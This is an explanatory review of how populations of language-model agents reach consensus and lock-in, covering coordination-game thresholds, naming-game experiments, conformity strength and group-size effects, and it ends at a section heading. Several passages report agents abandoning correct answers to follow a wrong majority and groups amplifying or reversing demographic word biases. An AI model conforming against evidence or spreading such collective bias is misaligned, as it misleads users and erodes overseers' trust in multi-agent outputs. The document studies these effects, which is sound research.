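# Consensus and lock-in among interacting AI agents under constant outside influence

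## What does it mean for AI agents to agree and stay agreed?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as writing a file or sending a message, and carries a task through many steps. When many agents work side by side and can observe one another, they may come to behave alike without being told to. *Consensus* is a state in which all or nearly all of them show the same behaviour or opinion. *Lock-in* is a consensus that persists even though an outside influence, or the agents' own preference, favours another behaviour. Economists, sociologists and physicists developed much of the theory long before language models existed, and researchers now apply it to populations of AI agents.

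In a hypothetical project, fifty copies of one model process data. Each copy saves its results in one of two file formats, A or B, and the others have to read them. Currently, five copies use A and forty-five use B. The agents learn what the others use only from a list of the other forty-nine's current formats, which the software pastes into each agent's prompt before it saves. Every prompt also includes the same standing instruction mildly recommending A. Does the group move to A?

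The setting is realistic. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic, all running the same model. They shared a code repository and a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might compound into outcomes that nobody wanted.

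Some vocabulary first. The two formats are the agents' options. An agent's *neighbours* are the agents whose choices it sees, here all forty-nine others. The *collective opinion*, m, is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B:

m = (agents on A − agents on B) / all agents = (5 − 45) / 50 = −0.8

This measure runs from −1, when everyone uses B, to +1, when everyone uses A. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) also uses its absolute value, which measures how far a group agrees regardless of what it agrees on. The absolute value is useful when a researcher averages repeated simulations, because a run that ends at −1 and another that ends at +1 average to zero even though both groups agreed completely.

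De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, set up populations of agents in a similar way, but with opinions instead of file formats. Each agent's prompt listed the other agents' current choices in shuffled order and offered no reward for any answer. One randomly chosen agent revised its choice at a time (*asynchronous updating*). Under *synchronous updating*, all agents revise at once, in rounds.

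### The coordination game

The fifty agents are in a *coordination game*, a situation in which each gains by choosing what the others choose. Nobody pays a language model to pick a file format, of course. The payoffs stand for whatever makes matching worthwhile, such as a conversion step saved. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, give each agent the following payoff from each neighbour, where q is a number between 0 and 1:

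| | Neighbour uses A | Neighbour uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses A** | 1 − q | 0 |
| **Agent uses B** | 0 | q |

The agent has to use one format towards everybody, and its total payoff is the sum over its neighbours. Its *best response* is the choice that pays most, given what the others are doing now. If a share x of the neighbours use A, then A is the best response when

x(1 − q) > (1 − x)q,
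which simplifies to x > q.

So q is the agent's *threshold*, the share of its neighbours that must choose A before the agent chooses it too. Thresholds can differ between agents, with large consequences for the group. Many threshold models let an agent switch only once, like a person who joins a riot and cannot leave it. Adam and colleagues let agents switch back and forth, which better suits the choice of a file format.

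Suppose both formats would be equally good without the instruction, so q is 0.5, and the instruction lowers q to 0.4. Matching on A then earns 0.6 and matching on B earns 0.4. An agent on B has only five users of A among its forty-nine neighbours, about 10%, so it stays on B. Each of the five agents on A has only four others to match with and would earn more on B, so they switch one by one, and m falls from −0.8 to −1. Every agent then earns 19.6 in total, whereas each would earn 29.4 if all fifty used A. But an agent that switches to A alone earns nothing, so they all stay on B.

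By the same calculation, a 40% share on A corresponds to a collective opinion of m = −0.2 among the neighbours. An agent with the instruction picks A when m is above −0.2, rather than above 0, so the instruction has the same effect as adding 0.2 to the collective opinion in favour of A. This constant influence on every agent towards one option is the *outside push*, e. A model may also have its own leaning towards one format, regardless of what the others do. This *bias*, h, adds in the same way, so an agent picks A when m + h + e is greater than zero. An operator can remove e by deleting the instruction, but h remains because it is part of the model.

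Bias also makes agreement harder to interpret. Fifty copies of one model may all write B because the model is biased toward B, and they would have done so without seeing one another's answers. To find out whether the copies are responding to one another, a researcher has to change the list of other agents' answers in the prompt and see whether the copies' choices change.

The zeros in the table are a simplification, since a mismatch may cost more on one side than on the other. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) gives the general rule. Let an agent on A earn a from a neighbour on A and b from a neighbour on B, and let an agent on B earn c from a neighbour on A and d from a neighbour on B. The threshold for choosing A is then

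(d − b) / (a − c + d − b).

Suppose B is plain text, which users of A can still import with some effort, so that c is 0.3 instead of 0. The other payoffs stay at 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The threshold rises from 40% to about 57%, so an agent whose neighbours split evenly now picks B, even though everyone would still earn most if everyone used A.

Under a best response, an agent's choice flips abruptly at the threshold. In real language models, the probability of choosing A instead rises along an S-shaped curve as more neighbours choose it. The *conformity strength*, β, is the steepness of that curve, or how sharply an agent's choice responds to the majority it sees. At β = 0, the other agents have no effect.

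### Pushes, committed agents and errors

The standing instruction always pushes every agent in the same direction by lowering the share of A-users each agent needs to see before choosing A itself. Other outside influences affect different parts of the calculation.

A *committed agent* never changes its choice, whatever the others do. Suppose all fifty agents use B and somebody adds ten programs hard-coded to write A. Each of the fifty keeps its 40% threshold, but the list in its prompt now shows ten users of A among fifty-nine neighbours, about 17%. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, notes that modellers have used committed agents to represent charismatic leaders and media signals. A modeller could therefore represent a newspaper that everyone reads as either a committed agent or a push. The choice matters because a fixed number of committed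 agents makes up a smaller share of what each agent sees as the group grows, whereas a push reaches everyone at full strength in a group of any size.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent with every reason to write B will occasionally write A. Starnini and colleagues caution that "noise" means many different things in this literature. For example, an agent may sometimes pick an option at random, or a mathematical model may add a random number to an opinion on a continuous scale. Only the random pick makes sense when agents choose between two file formats. Such random errors favour neither format, but a chance run of them towards the same one can move the group when a mild instruction cannot.

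### Reacting, remembering and retraining

Saying that the fifty agents have "learned" to use B can refer to processes whose effects last for very different lengths of time. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's behaviour as depending on its context (the text it receives) and its weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). Experience can change later behaviour only through one or the other.

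The simplest agents react only to the current context. In the populations studied by De Marzo and colleagues, an agent's prompt lists the other agents' current choices and includes nothing about the past, not even the agent's own last choice. Deleting that list would leave no trace in any agent of what the group had been choosing.

Other agents remember past interactions while their weights stay fixed. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), each agent keeps a list of the last labels it has heard from others, twenty by default, and each new label replaces the oldest. If the file-format agents had this kind of memory and a threshold of 40%, an agent that remembered twenty files in format B would stay with B until at least nine of the twenty were in A. One colleague changing format would not affect its choice, and even if all its colleagues changed, it would switch only after nine messages.

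Training can also change the model's weights. If the project's operators train the model on files the group has produced, a habit of writing B can become part of the weights. The habit then remains after the context is emptied and carries over to the next project, where it acts as a bias h. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe a trade-off between keeping experience in the context and keeping it in the weights. Experience in the context is available for the next task without training, but old and new experience compete for limited room. Experience in the weights doesn't take up that room, but updates are expensive, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others.

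### Staying agreed

Strictly, the fifty agents are in consensus only at m = −1 or m = +1. Starnini and colleagues point out that consensus in a society only ever means enough similarity by some chosen measure, which for two options is usually the size of the majority. If forty-eight agents use B and two use A, m is −0.92, and it is reasonable to say that the group agrees.

Full consensus on either format is always an equilibrium of the game because no agent gains by changing alone. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) shows that some networks also have equilibria in which agents agree within their cluster but clusters differ from one another. If the fifty agents worked in two teams that seldom read each other's files, one team could stay on A and the other on B.

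The group is in lock-in when all fifty agents write B while every prompt recommends A. The economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives an early account of lock-in. It begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, all drivers adopt it, and small inducements to individual drivers no longer have any effect. Arthur's test for lock-in is to improve the payoff of one option by an arbitrarily small amount, permanently, from some point on. The outcome is flexible if this can change how many people later choose each option, and locked in otherwise. Under this test, the fifty agents are locked in because the mild instruction recommending A does not change their choices.

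In Arthur's model, adopters choose a technology once and never switch, so lock-in happens through the choices of newcomers. The payoff table in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), reproduced in Puffert's *Path dependence*, shows how lock-in overrides taste. Half of the adopters value technology A two units above B, the other half value B two units above A, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add one unit to its value. Once either technology leads by more than twenty adoptions, even newcomers who would otherwise prefer the other one choose it.

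A strong enough influence can still break a lock-in. Arthur observed in 1983 that small subsidies will not bring back an excluded option, while large ones will drive out the dominant one, so a government that wants to keep both has very little room for error. The *tipping point* is the strength of influence, or the share of committed agents, at which an existing consensus stops being stable.

No agreement is perfectly safe when agents can make errors. A *metastable state* survives small disturbances for a long time even though another state is favoured. Consensus on B is metastable. Suppose errors put some of the fifty agents on A at the same moment, and the agents then revise one at a time. Everyone returns to B if nineteen or fewer are on A, and everyone moves to A if twenty-one or more are. At exactly twenty, the outcome depends on who revises first. Rare errors will hardly ever put twenty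 agents on A at once, so consensus on B can last a very long time.

A system shows *hysteresis* when its present state depends on past influence, so that removing the influence does not undo its effect. Suppose the operators replace the mild instruction with one strong enough to switch all fifty agents to A, then delete every instruction a week later. The agents stay on A because each sees the other forty-nine using it. A second group of fifty, with the same model and prompts but never given the stronger instruction, still uses B. De Marzo and colleagues call this a collective memory. No single agent has to remember anything, because the group's past is recorded entirely in what the agents are doing now.

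### Useful and harmful lock-in

Lock-in is good when drivers settle on one side of the road. Neither side is better, and all of the value comes from drivers agreeing and not switching on a whim. The same holds for a file format that every agent in a project can rely on.

Footbinding in China was a mistaken custom that persisted because a family that gave it up while others kept it harmed its daughter's chances of marriage. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, recount that the government began trying to abolish footbinding in 1665, but that the vast majority of women in northern rural counties still underwent it at the start of the twentieth century. From the 1910s on, the custom disappeared within about thirty years.

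Many cases are harder to judge. Puffert writes that more than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, taken over from horse-drawn coal carts, although most engineers have favoured something broader. The common gauge is useful because trains can run from one company's track to the next, even though it is probably second-best. The QWERTY keyboard has been disputed for longer. The economist Paul David presented it as an inferior layout that survived because typists had learned it and offices had bought it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the rival Dvorak layout is at most two to six percent more efficient, too little to justify retraining. More generally, they argued that people who can foresee a better outcome and can coordinate will reach it unless the costs of changing exceed the benefits. Puffert answers that people often lack that foresight when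 a standard takes hold.

Whether the fifty agents stay on B depends largely on whether anyone can change all their prompts at once. If a single team runs them, it can switch them all to A on Monday. If B persists anyway, either nobody has noticed or the old files would take too much work to convert. If fifty companies each run one agent, no one can switch them all, and each company has a good reason to leave its own agent on B.

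## Do AI agents reach a shared behaviour without being told to?

In the file-format example, forty-five of the fifty agents already used B. To learn how a group gets that far, experimenters have to start with no agreement. Two teams have done this with language models and published the results in *Science Advances*. Whole groups ended up making the same choice, whether or not the researchers rewarded a match. It is harder to explain why they agreed, because copies of one model often give the same answer without any contact.

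### The naming game

The *naming game* is a model of how a population settles on a word when nobody is in charge. In its classic form, a program picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker. The speaker sends a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete every other word they know. If not, the listener adds it to its list. Then the program picks another pair. The lists fill up with different words, then shrink until every agent has the same single word.

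Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put language models in the agents' place. Their standard group had 24 copies of one model, and each interaction went like this:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the same pool of ten letters, in shuffled order, and a record of its own last five interactions: its choice, its partner's choice and the points.
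3. Both agents choose a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their records, and the oldest entry drops out.

The prompt described a game between Player 1 and Player 2. The researchers never told the agents that their partners kept changing or that a larger group existed, and agents earned points only for matching their current partner.

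Agents started with empty memories and ten letters to choose from, so early matches were rare. Several letters were then about equally common until the whole group settled on one. This happened with all four models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (each with 70 billion parameters) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All except Llama 2, the weakest, settled on a single letter by about round 15, where the number of interactions in a round is proportional to group size. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups choosing among 26 letters.

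An agent can end up with the group's choice even though it sees only its own partners. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested two simple learning rules against the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a naming game. Under one rule, an agent repeats whatever has brought it the most reward. Under the other, it picks the letter its partners have chosen most often in recent memory, which is a best response to what it has seen. The second rule described the agents well, and it also makes a small lead grow. If 60% of a population uses one letter, a majority of five randomly met partners will favour that letter about 68% of the time.

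Language models don't follow the rules of the classic naming game exactly. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), a model plays the listener and answers yes or no to each proposed word. It makes two errors that can't happen in the classic game. It sometimes refuses a word that is already on its list, and sometimes accepts an unknown word and discards all the words it had.

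Researchers also have to decide when a population has reached consensus. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) requires a running rate of successful matches above 98%. With two words and random partners, the expected rate is (1 + m²)/2, where m is the difference between the two words' shares of choices, so a 98% rate means that about 99 in 100 choices are the same word.

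### Did the models already know the ending?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the 2025 result. They argued that the simulation code cuts an agent's stock of words down to the last word that matched, which makes repeating it trivial, and that the models' training data may have included how such games end. They described the game to fourteen models and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that an agent should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

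In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population. Every answer was one opponent. This matters because different pairs in a population first match on different letters, so an agent that stuck to its first successful letter would obstruct agreement.

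The measured choices support the reply. In a two-letter version with Llama 3.1, agents repeated a letter 99.4% of the time after one successful interaction. But when a match was followed by a mismatch, they switched to the latest partner's letter in 84% or 94% of cases, depending on the letter, so they were not holding on to their first success. The original paper also found that committed agents could overturn an established letter, which is hard to explain if agents were following a memorised script.

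The objection is more serious for anyone using language models as stand-ins for people than for anyone running a system of AI agents. In such a system, it matters less whether the agents converge because their training data included papers on coordination games, since they converge either way.

### Agreement without a reward

In their work on coordination beyond human scale, De Marzo and colleagues removed the points, the memory and the paired partners. Each agent saw a list of the others' current choices and picked one of two meaningless letters, k or z. Half the agents started with each letter. The researchers randomly swapped the letters' roles between steps so that a model's bias towards k or z would cancel out. They stopped a run once each agent had revised its choice ten times on average.

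In groups of 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all twenty runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards full agreement but did not reach it in the time allowed.

The models differ in conformity strength, β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. If m is the collective opinion among the others, the probability that an agent picks A is approximately

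P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to +1. The formula fitted nine of the ten models. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities.

Suppose 60% of the agents are on A, so that m = 0.2. With β = 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of picking A, and the majority tends to shrink. With β = 1, the chance is 60%, the same as the current share. With β = 3, it is 77%, and the majority grows. So following the majority can produce lasting order only if β exceeds 1.

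That is still short of full agreement. A large group settles near the value of m that solves m = tanh(βm). For β = 1.5 this is about 0.86, which leaves 7% of the agents on the minority option. The minority persists, although individual agents keep moving in and out of it.

A rough calculation gives the β needed for full agreement. In a unanimous group, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). With N agents, fewer than one will switch per round on average if N × e^(−2β) is below 1, so β must be above half the natural logarithm of N. That is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. The time to agree grows only with the logarithm of the group's size above this threshold, but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold could agree in principle but would take far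 too long in practice.

For most models, β also falls as the group grows, even though a larger group needs a higher β to agree. Poor counting does not seem to be the reason, since the models handled simple counting tasks about equally well at different lengths. The critical group size, where the actual β meets the required one, was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In one demonstration, the researchers let a group of 150 Llama agents split whenever it failed to agree. It kept splitting until the resulting groups, one of which had 25 agents, were small enough to agree.

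The figure of 1,000 is uncertain. The average times to agree come from five runs at most group sizes, but GPT-4 Turbo had only three runs at 500 agents and one at 1,000. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β at 1,000 agents was still well above the required 3.5, so the experiment found no upper limit for that model. The journal version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, accordingly puts the critical size for advanced models above 1,000. The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. If the trend held, current models could agree in much larger groups, but this is a guess based on ten models, all from 2024 or earlier.

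The University of Konstanz's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo, 2026), compares these sizes with the 150 to 200 relationships a person can supposedly maintain. No people took part in the experiment, and maintaining relationships is a different task from picking the more common of two letters. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient" and do not mean agents can already work together on complex tasks.

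### Influence, a shared prior or an unstable answer?

Both experiments used meaningless options, which largely rules out a *shared prior* (a bias common to all copies of a model). In the naming game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents without any memory chose about evenly among the ten letters, yet every group agreed, and different groups agreed on different letters. However, some letters won more often than others, and *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that such collective preferences depend on the number of agents.

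In most real projects, though, the options have meanings. When De Marzo and colleagues replaced k and z with "yes" and "no", the models' bias towards "yes" was so strong that swapping the roles no longer cancelled it.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, separates influence between agents from a shared prior. An agent with an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 sees a neighbour's opinion on the same scale. Yang varies only the neighbour's number and records the agent's new opinion. The slope of the new opinion against the neighbour's number is the *coupling gain*, which is 0 if the agent ignores the neighbour and 1 if it adopts the neighbour's opinion completely. A shared prior cannot produce a slope because it is the same whatever number the neighbour gives. Averaging over twenty repetitions removes most of the random variation in the answers.

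The coupling gain ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so when the neighbour's number rose by ten points, the agent's own opinion rose by 1.5 to 4.3 points. Rewording the prompt made little difference. All five models were influenced by what they saw, but the influence may not have been social. When Yang replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number, the slope changed only from 0.47 to 0.50 for DeepSeek and from 0.11 to 0.09 for Claude.

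The source does seem to matter in other tasks. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models compared the lengths of lines. The models were always right when alone, but when shown a group that had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too. They did so more often if the prompt described the group as scientists or judges than as kids or chatbots.

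Yang's second test compares where whole groups start and finish. If agents average their opinions, groups that start higher should finish higher, but if a shared prior determines the outcome, every group should finish in the same place. On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of four different models finished within about 1.5 points of their starting average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude groups that started at an average of 48 finished near 2, while Gemini groups stayed where they had started.

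Opinions that settled near 2 might have stopped there only because they reached the bottom of the scale, so Yang also asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water. The answer, 71, is well inside the scale. Qwen groups moved to about 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups again finished roughly where they had started. The same question can therefore produce agreement through a shared prior in one model and through averaging in another.

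Agents also change their answers for no visible reason. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions to five GPT-4o agents and kept the questions on which the first answers differed. They then had each agent answer again, in separate calls, with and without seeing the others' answers. Agents changed their answer 47% of the time when they saw the others' answers, but they also did so 37% of the time when they only reconsidered their own, so influence cannot explain all of the changes.

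Of the answers that agents kept after reconsidering privately, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agent saw the peers' choices. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Some of these changes may still be due to chance, because an agent that keeps its answer on one repeat could change it on the next, and when the peers are copies of the same model, a random change will often match a peer's answer. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, three identical calls to GPT-4o disagreed in 22.4% of comparisons on another set of questions. Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers on private reconsideration. On the main exam, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

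Another experiment by Hao and colleagues gives stronger evidence of influence because they chose the peers' answers themselves. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time when none of its four peers gave the correct answer, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. The large jump from one correct peer to two resembles a threshold.

Any influence agents have on one another may also be short-lived. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) measures how agents' assessments affect one another over ten steps and finds that the effect depends only on the current prompt.

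### Agreement by luck

Even when agents influence one another, their agreement may contain no information. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), agents named an object using neutral labels, with no rewards or correct answer. Groups of 24 GPT-4o agents choosing among three labels came to favour one, and each label won in some trials.

In Tanaka's explanation, an agent that is equally likely to use any label still has to send one, so it picks at random. The listener stores that label and becomes slightly more likely to use it, so the next listener is more likely to receive it too. Tanaka calls this *memetic drift*, after the random drift of genes in a population. If agents could send their full probabilities instead of a single label, an evenly balanced group would stay balanced.

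In the mathematical version, a listener moves a fraction α of the way towards the label it hears. Let U be the sum of the squares of the labels' average probabilities, so that U is 1 when everyone is certain of the same label. With K equally likely labels and N agents, the first interaction raises U on average by

(α² / N²) × (1 − 1/K).

This is tiny in a large group but always positive. When listeners copy outright (α = 1), mathematicians have proved that the group eventually agrees and that each label is equally likely to win. When listeners copy only partially, simulated groups also tend to settle on one label, but Tanaka has not proved that they must. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of interactions needed for agreement grew roughly with N², as the model predicts.

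How quickly a group agrees gives some indication of how it reached agreement. In a group of N agents, the time needed per agent grows in proportion to N under drift, to the square root of N in the classic naming game, and to the logarithm of N when agents strongly follow the majority. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that larger groups agreed at speeds similar to smaller ones, which looks more like majority-following than pure drift.

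### Where agreement fails

Groups can also fail to agree when they are told to. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and told the group to settle on one of these numbers. The agents saw one another's proposals and reasons, and had fifty rounds to reach the same number and vote to stop. No agent was trying to sabotage the group. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and most of the others ran out of time. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

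The models were small versions of Qwen3. The one with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and the one with 8 billion in 15.8%. Merely mentioning in the prompt that saboteurs might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. De Marzo told Dolan that adding goals or rewards would be expected to make coordination easier. That may be true when a strong model chooses between two letters, but an instruction to agree was not enough here, where the models had fifty-one possible numbers and a vote on when to stop.

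*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) compares such failures with what is mathematically possible. If B of N agents are saboteurs, a suitable algorithm can secure agreement whenever N is at least 3B + 1. Groups of prompted language models failed well within that range, where a conventional program would have succeeded.

Yang's experiments show that a test with one neighbour can badly mispredict what a group does. Six agents started with different opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and discussed them in ordinary prose. Yang separately measured how far a group's written arguments pulled a single agent's opinion on the same scale.

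| Model | Pull of one neighbour's number | Pull of a group's written arguments | Result of the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 | stayed split |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | stayed split |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | stayed split |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | nearly agreed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | nearly agreed |

The models that responded most to a single neighbour's number formed the groups that stayed split. Across sixteen models, a stronger pull from the group's arguments tended to go with a smaller final spread of opinions (correlation −0.70). The groups had only six to ten members and talked for a few rounds, so some of the split groups might have moved closer with more time.

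Some groups settle without agreeing as a whole. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed sixteen agents on fixed networks in which each could play with only three others. In networks with tight clusters and long paths between them, several letters survived. Longer memory made these groups settle sooner, but they settled into a divided state. In such a network, the 98% matching rate does not guarantee that the whole group agrees, because agents in two large clusters joined by a single link could match almost every time while half the population used one word and half the other.

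## Which behaviour do they settle on?

When copies of one model play the naming game, the group settles on a single option. Across many groups, one option often wins far more frequently than the others, even when the options are equally good and individual agents show no preference for it.

### Collective bias

Such a preference at group level is a *collective bias*. Sometimes it simply reflects the agents' own leaning. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, single agents with empty memories overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the groups. The surprising results came from a game with only two letters, Q and M. The researchers compared the first choices of agents with empty memories with the letter on which forty groups of each model settled:

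| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% of 5,000 | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% of 10,000 | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% of 10,000 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% of 10,000 | 26 of 40 |

All four first-choice figures are consistent with an even split. Llama 3 agents chose Q slightly more often at first, yet every group settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weak, since forty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

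The bias appears once agents have past interactions to remember. When a Llama 3.1 agent has played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, it next plays M 85% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, swapping them in this memory would make the agent play Q 85% of the time, but it does so only 45% of the time. Across the common memories, the share of M is 51% in an agent's first interaction, 49% in its second and 56% in its third. Each M an agent plays also enters its partner's memory, so M's lead grows.

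A model can develop a preference as it interacts with others even without instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 was almost neutral between two random strings at first (50.6% to 49.4%), but chose one of them 63% of the time in the second interaction.

### Larger groups are more predictable

The same three researchers and Romualdo Pastor-Satorras then varied the number of agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. Agents chose between the two words in a pair, such as "man" and "woman". The team picked eleven pairs because language models tend to be biased on them.

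Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so the team simulated groups instead. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The team recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, and used these probabilities in the simulations. They checked the recorded probabilities against live answers for 64 shorter memories. Four differed significantly, about as many as expected by chance. Live groups also behaved like simulated ones in the three cases the team compared, but the largest groups were only simulated.

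In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' preferences in three ways, each of which occurred with both GPT-4o and Llama:

- **Amplified:** single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that leaning would suggest.
- **Created:** single agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversed:** single agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

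Individual agents' leanings do not predict which behaviour a group will settle on. When choosing between "her" and "his", the four models had almost the same individual leanings, yet Phi-4 and QwQ groups favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his".

The favoured word was more likely to win in larger groups. For GPT-4o, "African" won 59.9% of the time in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of a hundred and practically always in groups of a thousand. The other models and word pairs showed the same trend, but the group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama on "short" and "tall", while QwQ needed about ten thousand on "Black" and "White".

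Size can also change which word a group favours. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" happened only with six or more agents. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, notes in its summary of the work that two groups with the same model and task can reach opposite outcomes only because one is bigger. A developer who tested five Llama agents would have predicted the wrong word for a group of fifty.

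These effects persisted when the team changed the points, the memory length and the randomness of the answers. In a version where agents also gave short reasons for their choices, groups still developed new biases that grew with group size. The team has not yet established whether reversals occur in that version.

### Why size matters

Chance matters less in a large group. If ten agents each pick one of two words at random, the share of either word typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points, compared with half a point for ten thousand agents. One word can therefore get far ahead by luck in a small group and spread to everyone within a few rounds. Neither word gets such a lead in a large group, so the effect of a slight but constant difference in how agents respond has time to accumulate.

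This also explains the reversals. An agent makes only its first choice with an empty memory and responds to a filled memory in every later interaction. Small groups often agree so early that first choices largely decide the outcome. Larger groups take longer to agree, so later choices matter more, and these can favour the other word.

Tanaka gives a formula for the balance between luck and bias. Suppose that a small bias h multiplies every speaker's odds of saying A by e^h, and let α again be the size of a listener's step towards the label it hears. If N agents start out undecided between A and B, then

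P(A wins) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α)).

When h = 0.02, an undecided agent says A 50.5% of the time. If α = 0.2, A then wins about 73% of the time with ten agents, 92% with 24 and 99% with fifty. Bias begins to outweigh chance when the number of agents, N, is around α/h, so a bias one hundredth as strong requires a group a hundred times as large. In Tanaka's test with GPT-4o, the winner varied between "Dog" and "Cat" in groups of eight, but "Cat" won every time in groups of 800.

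A leaning of this size is very hard to detect in a single agent. Even after 10,000 answers, the standard error is half a percentage point, as large as the leaning. A researcher would need about 40,000 answers for the leaning to be twice the standard error. So the agents in the Q and M experiment may have had small biases that the test missed. However, a hidden leaning towards M is unlikely to explain the Llama 3 result, because Llama 3's first choices leaned the other way. Tanaka's formula also cannot produce a reversal, because its bias is the same whatever an agent remembers.

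The theory in *Group size effects* does include memory. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. In a very large group,

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the double sum counts agents arriving in it. The equation is deterministic, so a group that starts with empty memories always follows the same path to the same outcome. A finite group fluctuates randomly around that path, and the fluctuations shrink as the number of agents grows.

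The path usually ends with every memory full of one word. A consensus is *stable* if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. The *basin of attraction* of a consensus is the set of starting points from which the group reaches it. If only one word has a stable consensus, a large group can settle only on that word. If both words do, the outcome depends on which basin contains the starting point. Near the border between the basins, the outcome would depend on chance even for a fairly large group, which helps explain why the group size needed to make the outcome certain varies so much.

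Sometimes neither consensus is stable. Large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more" therefore kept using both words.

### When the models differ

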